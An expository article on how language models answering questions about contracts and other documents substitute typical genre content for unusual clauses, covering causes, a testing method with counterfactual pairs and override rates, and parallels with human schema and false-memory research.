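# Genre templates overriding the specific document in language model answers

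## What it means for a genre template to override a document

Template override is an error language models make when they answer questions about a document. The model answers with what documents of that kind usually contain, even though the document it was given contains something different or nothing on the point.

In a constructed example, a hotel hires a cleaning company under a services agreement whose termination clause reads, "The Customer may terminate this Agreement on 7 days' written notice." No other clause lets anyone end the contract early. The hotel's manager pastes the whole agreement into a chatbot and asks who can terminate it, and how. The model answers that either party may terminate on 30 days' notice. Nothing in the agreement supports this answer, though it would fit many other services agreements. If the manager believes it, the hotel will pay for 23 days of cleaning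 it does not need, and the manager will worry that the cleaning company might end the contract early, which it has no right to do.

A genre template is the content, order and wording that documents of one kind usually share. A default term is the provision that the market or the law would lead a reader to expect on a given point. Here the default is termination by either side on 30 days' notice, and the hotel's actual clause is an off-template term. Researchers have rarely tested whether a model's answer follows an unusual clause that is visible in the document. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related problems, chiefly contradicted facts and hidden clauses.

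### Where the expectation comes from

A language model is a program that estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Its developers train it by running it over billions of sentences. At each step the program predicts the next piece, and a correction procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, its parameters, so that the piece that really followed becomes a little more likely next time. To answer a question, the trained model makes the same kind of prediction over and over, adding one piece at a time. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product of these steps:

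P(a | Q, C) = P(a₁ | Q, C; θ) × P(a₂ | a₁, Q, C; θ) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂, Q, C; θ) × …

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the pieces of the answer, Q is the question, θ is the model's parameters, and C is the context, which is the text given to the model with the question, including the source document. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from training alone, without a document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes it as knowledge encoded in the model's weights (its parameters). *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives a simple example. A model that receives the words "The capital of Hungary is" will probably continue with "Budapest", even though the answer isn't in the context.

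Every factor of the product depends on both C and θ, so the formula has no separate step in which the model finds the termination clause and then reports it. The model can answer 7 because the clause contains that number, or 30 because so many other agreements contained it.

Those other agreements are numerous and very alike. Drafters seldom start from a blank page. *The Representation of Legal Contracts* describes how drafters in engineering work from model forms issued by professional bodies and, where no form exists, often adapt an earlier contract of a similar type. *The Strategy of Boilerplate* observes that even sophisticated parties with able counsel commonly sign agreements made up largely of traditional terms. *The Material Contracts Corpus* (2025) identified 1,254,161 contracts in the public filings that American listed companies make to their securities regulator. Boilerplate also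 appears outside contracts. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) grouped official decisions by similarity, examined the central document of each group, and found boilerplate in the great majority of them.

Training on formulaic text rewards a model for predicting the standard wording of a clause. The model therefore learns a genre prior, which is the probability it gives to an answer based on the kind of document, before it uses the words of the specific document.

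Xie and Liang (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, supply a theoretical reason to expect such a thing. They argue that, to continue a long document coherently, a model in training has to infer a hidden property of the document as a whole, which they call a latent concept. Its prediction is then an average over the possible concepts, each weighted by how well it fits the text so far:

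P(answer | text) = Σ P(answer | concept, text) × P(concept | text)

If the concept is "services agreement", the title, definitions and signature block push its weight close to 1 long before the termination clause comes up, which brings in the usual content of services agreements. Xie and Liang proved their result for a simplified family of artificial languages and tested it on a small synthetic dataset. They were explaining how models learn a task from examples in a prompt, and did not study questions about contracts. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) surveys later theory in the same line, including an upper bound on a model's error that shrinks as the text in the context grows. This suggests that more text helps a model recognise the type of document, but not that the model will give enough weight to one unusual clause.

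Suppose the genre alone makes mutual termination 20 times as likely as termination by the customer only (the number is invented). By Bayes' rule, the customer-only reading is then more likely only if the words of the clause favour it by more than 20 to 1. A plain clause, properly read, does so easily. On this account, the template overrides the document only when the prior is strong and the model gives the clause's words too little weight.

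A model's prior does not always determine its answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was told to answer only from the supplied passages. Given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it got 83.7% of the questions right without any passages and under a different instruction. The questions tested general knowledge, and an irrelevant passage is easy to recognise as unhelpful. A contract that covers termination in an unusual way gives the model no such obvious cue to hold back.

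### Three forms of the error

The hotel example is a case of replacement, in which the answer substitutes the default for an off-template term in the document. Contracts offer many opportunities for this. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study that tested models on hidden contract clauses, law professors Arbel and Hoffman mention a licence that lets the licensee sublicense its rights to anyone without the licensor's prior consent. A model that read this licence and answered that sublicensing needs consent would be replacing the term.

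A model can also add a usual term that the document lacks. Suppose the hotel's agreement has no limit on liability, and the manager asks what the limit is. The model answers that it equals the fees paid in the previous twelve months. This error is harder to catch because no clause contradicts it, so a checker has to read the whole agreement to be sure that the limit is missing. Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) point out in *LegalHalluLens* that people may rely for months on an invented liability cap that reviewers missed. Such gaps in contracts are common. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) used a test set in which annotators had compared 123 contracts with a fixed list of statements, and in 903 of 2,091 judgments (43%), the contract did not mention the point.

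In the last of the three forms, the language model mistakes a changed text for the familiar original. It is misled by a particular text it knows, rather than by similar documents in general, as in the other two forms. The Institution of Electrical Engineers' model form of 1988 has a section on which contract documents prevail when they conflict, and it gives the special conditions precedence over the general ones. *The Representation of Legal Contracts* describes an actual contract whose drafters used the model form but replaced the text of that section. A language model that recognised the form and recited the published order of precedence would be answering about the wrong document. This mistake becomes easier to make when drafters keep more of the original.

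### Errors and inferences that resemble it

Many systems never show the model the whole document. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first searches a collection for passages relevant to the question, then gives the model those passages as context. If the search misses the termination clause, the model cannot follow it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which such a system tells an insurance officer that a policy covers damage from a burst geyser (a water heater), although an exclusion clause rules it out. The system may have cut the clause in two or ranked it too low, so that it never reached the model. The error can be a case of a template overriding visible text only if the model received the clause and contradicted it.

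The book proposes a rule for telling retrieval failures from generation failures. If the context lacked the needed passages, the error counts as a retrieval failure, even if the answer was faithful to what the model received. If the context was adequate and the answer departs from it, the error counts as a generation failure. If retrieval and generation both look fine, a person should check the reference answer. On 600 simulated wrong answers with planted causes, the rule agreed with the planted cause 91% of the time. In real use, the scores it relies on come from another model, so that model's mistakes affect them. The rule also doesn't identify what went wrong in generation, and a genre prior is only one possible cause.

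The two faults can occur in the same answer, because a model that lacks the clause may give the default instead of saying that it cannot tell. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) found that larger models did very well when the context held enough to answer the question, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it did not. Anyone checking whether the genre template overrode a clause should therefore first confirm that the clause was in the context.

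In an ordinary misreading, the model uses the document but gets it wrong. A model that answers "the supplier may terminate on 7 days' notice" has used the clause but swapped the parties, and no template explains the swap. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar distinction for facts. They gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned, and separated errors in which the model answered from its own knowledge from errors in which it took the wrong information from the passage. With ordinary prompting, the first kind made up 13.6% and 16.4% of cases on their two question sets, and the second kind 5.2% and 7.1%. Single answers can be hard to classify. "Either party, on 7 days' notice" might be a partial override or a careless reading of "the Customer". The pattern over many documents is a better sign, because overrides should cluster on the default term while misreadings should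 scatter.

Some answers rightly go beyond the text because the law supplies a term that the parties left out. Mayer Brown's *What Happens if a Contract Does Not Specify an End Date?* (2026) describes a dispute very similar to the hotel's. The architect Zaha Hadid licensed her name to her company under an agreement that was to continue "indefinitely". The licensor could terminate on three months' notice, but the licence gave the company no express right to terminate. In February 2026 the English Court of Appeal held that the company could still terminate on reasonable notice. The court reasoned that an indefinite contract is not necessarily perpetual, and that an express right for one side does not by itself exclude an inferred right for the other.

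If the hotel's agreement had no end date, an English lawyer might well tell the manager that the cleaning company can leave on reasonable notice. The model's answer would still be wrong, because the hotel's own notice period would still be 7 days and "reasonable" does not mean 30. In the Hadid case, the court accepted a year. The inference also depends on the place and the type of contract. The Australian law firm Macpherson Kelley reports a 2026 decision in which Queensland's Court of Appeal refused to imply a right to terminate a hospital contract on reasonable notice. The West Virginia Legislature's *Absence of specific time provisions; notice of termination* lets either party terminate a contract for continuing sales of goods with no fixed duration, unless they have agreed otherwise, but cleaning is a service. To justify such an inference, a model has to name the law it relies on and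 make sure the inference fits the facts of the contract. The model in the example did neither, and presented the default as something the agreement provided.

### A prior about a class of documents

Most research on models that disregard their context deals with remembered facts. In the standard test, which Fouilhé and colleagues repeated on 31 models, the prompt gives a false capital for some country and then asks for the capital. This is a knowledge conflict, in which the context and the model's parametric knowledge support different answers. The experimenters can check what the model knew beforehand by asking without the false statement. Some smaller models seemed to follow the context faithfully when asked who wrote a book, but this check showed that they could not name a single author unaided, so they had no knowledge that conflicted with the context.

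The hotel's notice period can't be checked in the same way, because the contract may be a week old and the model has never seen a true answer for it. Without the document, the model can only report what such contracts tend to contain. The hotel's clause does not refute that generalisation, since most services agreements could allow either side to terminate even if this one is an exception. When a prompt says that Poland's capital is London, either the prompt or the model's memory is wrong, but the hotel's contract and the generalisation can both be right. The error is in applying the generalisation to this contract.

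Results about remembered facts should be applied to genre priors with some caution, because a single well-known fact and a loose regularity across a million contracts may not influence an answer in the same way. The results apply most safely to changed versions of familiar texts, where the model may have memorised the original much as it memorised the name of a capital city. Augenstein warns that conflicts between context and memory are rare in the passages that real systems retrieve, and that artificial test sets exaggerate their effect. Rates from such tests therefore do not show how often an ordinary user will meet the error.

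### Why the failures fall on unusual clauses

The genre prior helps with most questions. It lets a model find the termination provisions under a heading like "Duration", or make sense of a badly scanned page. It also often predicts the content correctly. When Arbel and Hoffman gave models little more than a contract's title and a description of the dispute, the models still identified the effect of a hidden clause 68% of the time. People rely on similar expectations, and they too can misremember an unusual event as a usual one.

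But a prior is reliable only to the extent that the document is typical. Suppose 95 of a hundred clauses follow the template and five depart from it. A model that ignored the text and recited the defaults would get all five departures wrong and still have an excellent average score of 95%.

The five nonstandard clauses are often the reason someone opens the document. A hotel manager who knows the trade can guess what a standard termination clause says, but not that this agreement differs, perhaps because somebody bargained for the difference and paid for it in the price. Spot checks offer little protection, because most of the clauses a reader checks will be standard ones, and the model's correct answers on those will lead the reader to trust it.

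## How template override is measured

Ordinary contracts contain few unusual clauses, so a tester measuring template override has to add some. The tester also needs to record how the model answers without the document.

Much of the method comes from research on remembered facts. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that came with a passage containing the answer, replaced the answer throughout the passage with a different one, and asked again. A model that still gave the original answer was relying on its training. Replacing the answer in this way is a counterfactual edit, a controlled change to a document that changes the right answer.

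### Building the pairs

The tester first picks a point on which documents of the genre have a clear default. For the hotel's cleaning agreement, that could be who may end the contract early, since by default either party may. Governing law would work badly because it depends on where the parties are.

The tester then writes two versions of the agreement. The standard version reads, "Either party may terminate this Agreement on 30 days' written notice." The off-template version replaces "Either party" with "The Customer". The rest of each version is consistent with its clause. Unlike the hotel's actual clause, the off-template clause differs from the template in only one way, which makes wrong answers easier to classify.

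The model answers the question "Who may terminate this agreement early?" about each version in a separate conversation. Reading the clause and reciting the default lead to different answers only on the off-template version. On the standard version both lead to "either party", so a right answer proves little, but a wrong answer points to a badly worded question or a general reading problem.

The tester also asks the same questions without showing the model the document. The model's score on these is the withheld-document baseline. For their title-only test, Arbel and Hoffman told the models that the user had failed to attach the contract. The baseline shows whether the model shares the tester's idea of the default and how much of the answer the model can infer from the question. In an early trial on 60 agreements, Arbel and Hoffman's models answered 76% of yes-or-no questions correctly from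 a description of the dispute alone.

One answer is weak evidence of what a model expects, so the baseline question should be repeated. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave models documents containing false claims, and used a question only if every model got it right at least 80% of the time without the document. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) describes a different check, in which the model sees its own unaided answer and has to state whether it stands by it. When these procedures are applied to contracts, the unaided answer need not be correct. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, a study of conflicts in code generation, treat whatever the model answers to the bare question as its parametric knowledge, right or wrong. That approach suits the hotel's contract because no unaided answer about it could count as correct.

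Finally, the tester sorts the answers on the off-template version into three groups: the document's term ("only the customer"), the default term ("either party") and everything else. The last group includes refusals, answers that name the wrong party, and answers that give both terms without choosing. Multiple-choice questions simplify the sorting, and Arbel and Hoffman used them in their main study to avoid judgement calls about partly correct answers. But this format may make the test too easy, because an option reading "only the customer" could prompt the model to look for that restriction. Free answers are closer to what the hotel's manager would see, but someone has to grade them.

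### Two override rates

The basic measure is the share of off-template questions that the model answers with the default:

override rate = default answers on off-template items ÷ all answers on off-template items

A second measure keeps only the items on which the model also gives the default when the document is withheld:

conditional override rate = default answers on those items ÷ all answers on those items

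The first rate estimates how often a user who asks about clauses like these will get the default instead of the actual term. The second, conditional rate is better evidence of the cause, because if the model would not predict mutual termination without seeing the clause, its answer "either party" is more likely to be a slip than an override. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), a study of facts in retrieved passages, supports the distinction. One model kept to the original value in 13.2% of cases where it could produce that value unaided, and in 2.9% where it could not. Even the conditional rate can't establish the cause of any single answer, since a model that would predict the default can still misread the clause.

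### An example with 200 pairs

Suppose a tester writes 200 pairs, each based on a different agreement, and gets the following invented results.

| Condition | Off-template answer | Default answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 0 | 194 | 6 |
| Off-template version | 164 | 24 | 12 |
| Document withheld | 6 | 150 | 44 |

The override rate is 24 out of 200, or 12%. Twenty-two of the 24 default answers were on the 150 items where the model also gave the default unaided, so the conditional rate is 22 out of 150, or 14.7%. On the other 50 items, the model gave the default twice, a rate of 4%.

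Another 200 agreements would give somewhat different figures, so each rate needs a confidence interval. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which suits rates close to 0 or 1:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The Wilson interval is 8.2% to 17.2% for 24 out of 200, and 9.9% to 21.2% for 22 out of 150. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small counts. For 2 out of 50 it gives −1.4% to 9.4%, which includes impossible negative rates, while the Wilson interval is 1.1% to 13.5%. Estimating a 12% rate to within about two points either way would take roughly 1,000 pairs.

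These intervals assume that the answers are independent. If the tester had taken four clauses from each of 50 agreements, one confusing agreement could cause four wrong answers, and the uncertainty would be greater than the intervals show. The usual remedy is to resample whole agreements many times and see how much the rate varies. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms*, which tested models on strategic games, resampling whole groups of related trials widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1.

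Pairing also allows a direct comparison of the two versions. Suppose the model answered only the standard version correctly in 32 pairs and only the off-template version correctly in 2. McNemar's test, included in the software library *evalci* (2026), uses just these 34 pairs. If the unusual term made no difference, the pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 32 to 2 would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. This would show that the model does worse on unusual terms, but not that it replaces them with the default.

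To identify override, a tester has to look at what the wrong answers were. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on passages about famous subjects and on matched versions in which every name, number and date was fictitious. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the passage, all nine did significantly worse on the fictitious versions. Familiar content helped them reason, but when they failed on the fictitious versions, they gave the answer from the real passage only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. A tester who saw only the fall in accuracy could have mistaken it for override.

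Published rates also use different denominators, so they are not directly comparable. Tighidet and colleagues divide by wrong answers only, which in the 200-pair example would give 24 out of 36, or 67%. Longpre and colleagues leave out the "other" group and divide by the answers that match either source, which would give 24 out of 188, or 12.8%. Neither figure estimates how often a user would get the default. Leaving out the "other" group can also make a model look steadier than it is, because Longpre and colleagues found that conflicts pushed many answers into it.

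### How overall accuracy hides the error

Half the documents in the 200-pair test are off-template by design, far more than in an ordinary test set. Suppose the same model answers 2,000 questions about real contracts, 100 of them about off-template terms, with the same error rates as above. It gets 57 of the 1,900 standard questions wrong (3%) and 18 of the 100 off-template questions wrong (18%), for an overall accuracy of 96.3%. Twelve of its 75 errors are overrides. An otherwise identical model that made no override errors would score 96.9%, and few buyers would notice the difference.

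The results from Tighidet and colleagues show a milder version of the same effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% on the real passages and 92.3% on the fictitious ones, so its error rate was 1.78 times as high on the fictitious passages.

### Controls

Even an edit unrelated to templates might confuse a model. The main control is therefore an equally small edit to a term with no strong default, such as changing the day the cleaning company delivers its weekly report from Tuesday to Thursday. If the model gets 7% of these control questions wrong and 18% of the off-template ones, the default accounts for the difference of 11 percentage points.

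A second kind of control changes the wording but not the meaning. Longpre and colleagues swapped a name for an alias, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked models whether the facts of a case violated one article of the European Convention on Human Rights, then asked about an unrelated article. The verdict changed in 31.0% to 58.6% of cases, depending on the model, but just rewording the original question changed it in 13.8% to 23.3%. They also ran the comparison on cases where the correct verdicts for the two articles differed, since otherwise a model could be right to give the same verdict twice. For the same reason, the edit in a contract test must change the correct answer.

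The tester has to edit every place that mentions the term. Contracts often repeat their main terms in a summary table, a schedule or a cross-reference, and a model that takes "either party" from an unedited line in the summary has still used the document. Abbas and colleagues found that changing the text of passages but not their titles had roughly doubled their measured rates. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) deliberately planted inconsistencies in real contracts to see whether models could find them. A default answer about such a contract might have support in the text, in which case it would not count as an override.

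Replacement terms also need to be plausible. A notice period of 3,000 days would look like a typing error, and a model that "corrected" it to 30 might be helping the user. Tighidet and colleagues drew their fictitious numbers from limited ranges and kept dates in order and totals consistent, which avoided impossibilities such as a person living to 800. In Luo and colleagues' tests, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible false claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. A test full of bizarre clauses would therefore mostly measure how models treat apparent mistakes. A test needs clauses like the hotel's, which is unusual but sensible.

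The clause should be in the same position within each pair but in different positions across pairs, so that a weakness in reading the middle of long documents isn't mistaken for a genre effect. Arbel and Hoffman found no relation between accuracy and a clause's position, but their models were guessing at clauses that weren't in the text they were given. Their finding is therefore weak evidence about whether a model overlooks a clause on page 40 of a document it has been given.

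The tester should score warnings separately from answers. "Only the customer may terminate, which is unusual, so check the signed copy" reports the document's term and belongs with the correct answers. "The clause names only the customer, but either party may terminate" is a default answer, though it tells the reader that the clause exists. Luo and colleagues recorded both which source an answer followed and whether it mentioned the conflict. Only about a third of answers in their multiple-choice test mentioned it. Their documents were false, so following them was the mistake, whereas a contract is normally the authority on what its parties agreed. Warnings can also appear when the context is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports a method that flagged a conflict in 49.7% of one model's remaining wrong answers and 38.3% of another's, but also in 12.7% and 14.2% of cases where the context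 was right.

### Why the clause must be visible

Arbel and Hoffman hid contract clauses from models to measure how much the rest of a contract reveals about a missing term, and they checked the models' answers against the hidden text. The models' accuracy was 93.6% on clauses that matched the default and 59.8% on clauses that departed from it. This is evidence of a strong prior, but the default is a sensible guess when the clause is hidden. Only a test that shows models the clause can determine whether they still favor the default after reading it.

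The two kinds of test work well together. A tester can ask about the hotel's agreement with only the title, then with the termination clause hidden, then with the whole text. If the model answers "either party" the first two times and "only the customer" the third, it had the prior and corrected it after reading the clause. If it answers "either party" all three times, the prior has probably overridden the clause. If it already answers "only the customer" with the clause hidden, other parts of the agreement reveal the term. Such an item is a weak test of override because the rest of the document helps the model answer correctly. A test made up mostly of such items would make the override rate look lower than it is for clauses that stand alone.

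## Gist memory in people and its tests in language models

People who recall a text often report details that are typical of such texts but did not appear in that one. Psychologists have studied these errors since the 1930s, and researchers have recently given some of the same tests to language models. The experiments help explain what kind of failure a template override is, but none of them measures it directly. Those on people took the material away before asking about it, and those on models used word lists and invented facts rather than documents with unusual clauses.

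### Schemas and scripts

In *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described asking English readers to retell a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", at intervals from minutes to years. Their versions became shorter and more like an English story. Canoes became boats, and seal hunting became fishing. Bartlett concluded that people usually rebuild what they read from a few remembered details and a schema, an organised body of past experience with similar things, rather than reproducing a stored copy. Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, define schemas as higher-order mental structures that help to explain how old knowledge interacts with new. An experienced reader's general knowledge of termination clauses is a schema in this sense, and its nearest equivalent in a language model is the genre prior.

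A script is a schema for a routine activity, such as eating in a restaurant. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, first checked that people share such scripts by asking 161 students to list the usual actions in one of five activities. The 33 students who described a restaurant meal listed 730 actions in total, and all but four appeared on more than one student's list.

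Bower and colleagues had 18 students read 18 short stories, each of which mentioned only some of the actions in its script. In one, John feels unwell, decides to see the doctor, checks in with the receptionist and looks through some magazines, but no sentence mentions him arriving at the office. After 20 minutes on another task, the students wrote down each story as exactly as they could. Between 19% and 31% of the actions they wrote down belonged to the script but had not been in the story.

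The rate was higher when students had read other versions of the same script. Some scripts appeared in one story and others in two or three, such as visits to a doctor, a dentist and a chiropractor. Unstated actions made up 19% of what students recalled when they had read one version, 31% when they had read two, and 28% when they had read three. In a second experiment, 45 students rated how sure they were that they had read a sentence, from 1 (sure they had not) to 7 (sure they had). With one version of the script, the average rating was 5.46 for sentences from the stories, 3.91 for unstated script actions and 1.71 for other false sentences. With three versions, the rating for unstated actions rose to 4.81, while the rating for real sentences barely changed. Reading about Bill at the dentist made students surer that they had read actions that the story about John at the doctor never mentioned.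 Similarly, a lawyer who reviews several services agreements in one morning might remember a clause from another agreement as part of the hotel's.

To explain the result, Bower and colleagues proposed that reading a story leaves traces in two places. The reader records the story's statements and also activates the matching actions in the general script. Unstated actions become slightly active too, because the whole script is in use, and activation from several stories adds up. When later asked whether a sentence was in the story, the reader first searches the record of that story. If the sentence isn't there, the reader turns to the script and accepts the sentence if the corresponding action is active enough. The reader can't tell which story activated the action. Because the record fades, more of the reader's answers come from the script as time passes.

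Expectations distort memory for places as well. Brewer and Treyens (1981) had people wait in an office for about 35 seconds, took them to another room and asked them to write down everything they had seen. Nine of the 30 people listed books, though the office had none. According to Macmillan's *False Memories of a Psychology Professor’s Office*, a textbook account of the experiment, people also falsely remembered a filing cabinet, a telephone and a lamp.

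### Lists with a missing word

Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, produced false memories using only lists of words. They adapted a 1959 study by James Deese, and psychologists call the procedure the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) paradigm. People study a list such as *bed, rest, awake, tired, dream*, in which every word is associated with a word the experimenter has left out, called the critical lure (here, *sleep*).

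In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, people wrote down the lure in 40% of their attempts to recall a list. In the second, which used more and longer lists, the figure was 55%. On a later recognition test, people accepted 81% of the lures for lists they had already tried to recall and 72% for lists they had not, slightly higher than the rates for words that had been on the lists (79% and 65%).

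*Norms for word lists that create false memories* (Stadler, Roediger and McDermott) tested 36 lists of the same design and found that some produced false memories much more often than others. Contract terms probably vary in a similar way, which is another reason to run the withheld-document baseline on every clause.

Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) point out that false-memory studies typically leave out the item people most expect, such as books in an office. This makes prior knowledge look mostly harmful, because the studies exclude cases where the expectation would have been right. Testing a language model only on clauses that depart from the genre template would make its genre prior look mostly harmful for the same reason.

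The books and the word that people falsely remembered also correspond to only one form of template override, in which the model adds a term the document lacks, such as the invented liability cap. The change to Bartlett's canoes is closer to the form in which the model replaces a term, as it did with the hotel's termination clause.

### Gist and verbatim traces

Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store two memories of an experience side by side, whereas Bartlett's account has a single memory that the schema reshapes. Verbatim traces preserve the surface details of the experience, and gist traces preserve its meaning (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025, *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*). When the verbatim trace is weak, people reconstruct the details from the gist and from what they already know.

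The two traces have opposite effects on a lure. *Sleep* fits the gist of its list perfectly, so the gist trace favours accepting it. A verbatim trace of the words that really were on the list can lead the person to reject it. For a word that was on the list, both traces favour acceptance. A simplified version of the theory's mathematics shows what follows. Let V be the probability that a person retrieves a verbatim trace, and G the probability that the gist makes a word seem familiar when they don't:

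P(accept a studied word) = V + (1 − V) × G

P(accept the lure) = (1 − V) × G

Suppose G is 0.8 and V is 0.5 soon after study (both values are invented). The person accepts 90% of studied words and 40% of lures. If V falls to 0.1 after a few days while G stays the same, the person accepts 82% of studied words and 72% of lures. Recognition of studied words has declined only slightly, but false recognition has nearly doubled. The theory predicts this pattern because verbatim traces fade faster than gist traces. It also predicts that a longer list on one theme will increase false recognition by strengthening the gist, and that anything that helps people retrieve the exact words will reduce it.

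If the traces are separate, a person could remember the gist of a list without remembering any of its words. *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items* reports evidence for this from an experiment in which people saw words for as little as 20 milliseconds each. They falsely recognised related words even in conditions where they could not recognise the words they had seen.

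In *Is Memory Schematic?* (1983), Joseph Alba and Lynn Hasher reviewed the evidence for the idea that a schema selects what people store, reduces it to its meaning and adjusts it to fit their expectations. They argued that memory is far more detailed than this idea allows, since people often remember exact wording and incidental facts. The results from Bower and colleagues fit this criticism quite well, because after 20 minutes their students still recalled roughly two to four times as many stated actions as unstated ones. An expectation can therefore distort people's answers even when they still remember much of the original detail.

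### When people remember the unusual detail

People often remember details that don't fit a schema better than details that do, so schemas don't simply erase whatever doesn't fit them. Lew and Howe describe such details as both more memorable and less prone to false recollection. Graesser, Gordon and Sawyer (1979), in *Recognition memory for typical and atypical actions in scripted activities*, tested the explanation that people store a pointer to the general script plus a separate tag for each atypical action. Someone who remembered the hotel's contract this way would have stored "ordinary services agreement, except that only the customer can terminate". They would remember the exception well, but could not say which of the ordinary clauses were really there.

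People remember some kinds of departure from a script better than others. Bower and colleagues inserted unexpected events into six script-based stories and asked 24 students to recall the stories after about ten minutes. The students recalled 53% of these interruptions, 38% of the ordinary script actions and 32% of irrelevant remarks, such as a note about a menu's typeface. Among the interruptions, they recalled 60% of obstacles, which stop the activity until someone deals with them (a customer can't read the French menu), and 56% of distractions, which give the character something more urgent to do. They recalled only 42% of errors, in which a routine step has the wrong outcome (a customer orders a hamburger and gets a hot dog). That was not reliably better than their recall of the ordinary actions.

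An off-template term is usually more like the hot dog than the French menu. The termination clause in the hotel's agreement is where a reader would expect it, only its content is unusual, and nothing in the document draws attention to it. The human evidence therefore gives little reason to expect such a clause to stand out, although the experiment was small and the difference between the kinds of interruption might not hold for other stories. The experiment also counted only what the students recalled, so it can't show how often they misremembered the hot dog as a hamburger.

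Even the advantage for striking events can disappear. After a week, people may recall a story's typical actions better than its striking ones, because they can reconstruct the typical actions from the script.

### Word lists given to language models

In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave the word-list test to six openly available models as part of a set of memory and executive-function tests. Each model received 12 lists in an opening message, followed by 168 messages that each asked whether one word had been on them. The researchers repeated the test with 30 versions of the instructions and did not let the models reason in writing before answering. The table shows how often each model correctly said that a word had not been on the lists. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

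| Model | Unrelated words rejected | Lures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 100% | 100% |

People tested on the same lists accept about 70% of the lures, while the larger models hardly ever accepted one. Gemma 2 9B made the same kind of mistake as people, accepting a fifth of the lures but no unrelated words. Qwen2 7B made more mistakes, but it made them equally often on unrelated words, so the lists' themes can't have been the cause.

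Cao and colleagues found a small effect in a stronger model, GPT-4.1, which they gave a list of 120 words drawn from eight themes. It recognised every studied word, and accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of other unstudied words. With eight themes, 11.4% is about one lure per run. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, accepted no lures. Cao and colleagues count the GPT-4.1 result as a parallel with human false memory, but 11% is far below the 72% and 81% that Roediger and McDermott found. The formula above may explain the large gap. A model with the list in its context can have a V close to 1, in which case it will reject the lure however strong the gist is.

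Another of their experiments shows that a model can make false-memory errors with the text in its context. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 980 invented pairings of objects and locations, then asked about real pairings and about new combinations of the same objects and locations. Some objects had a single location and others had up to 20. They measured the model's evidence for each pairing as

a = log [P(old) ÷ P(new)]

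where P(old) is the probability that the model gives to the answer that the pairing was in the list. For objects with one location, the average for false combinations was about −4.7, which corresponds to odds of about 110 to 1 against. For objects with 20 locations it was about 0, or even odds. The share of false combinations that the model accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%, while it went on accepting at least 97% of the real pairings. False acceptances also became more common as the test went on and the context grew longer.

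The objects and places were made up, so no genre template was involved. The result is closer to misreading a contract by attaching one party's right to the other. But it does show that a model can have every fact in its context and still fail to check a claim against the exact text, particularly when the context is long and its parts are similar. A contract with several parties, notice periods and cross-references is a milder version of that test.

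A model that resists lures may still override an unusual clause, because a question like "Was *sleep* on the list?" directs it to the text and includes the word to look for. The hotel manager's question, "Who can terminate, and how?", does neither, so a model can answer it fluently from the genre alone. A fairer comparison would ask the model whether the agreement contains the words "either party may terminate", which it might well answer correctly even if it got the manager's question wrong. The models in these studies are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to current performance on either task.

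### False alarms in search by meaning

The lure does much better against systems that store only the meaning of a text. Many retrieval systems convert each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts the user's question in the same way and returns the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings, x and y, is cosine similarity:

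cos(x, y) = (x · y) ÷ (|x| |y|)

It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, tested several kinds of memory system on 24 of the published word lists. They counted an embedding system as accepting a word if the word was close enough to the centre of the list's embeddings, and set the threshold so that no unrelated word passed. A standard embedding database accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%). A system that linked similar items in a network, and used a smaller embedding model, accepted 5 (20.8%). Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with the list in its context, accepted none.

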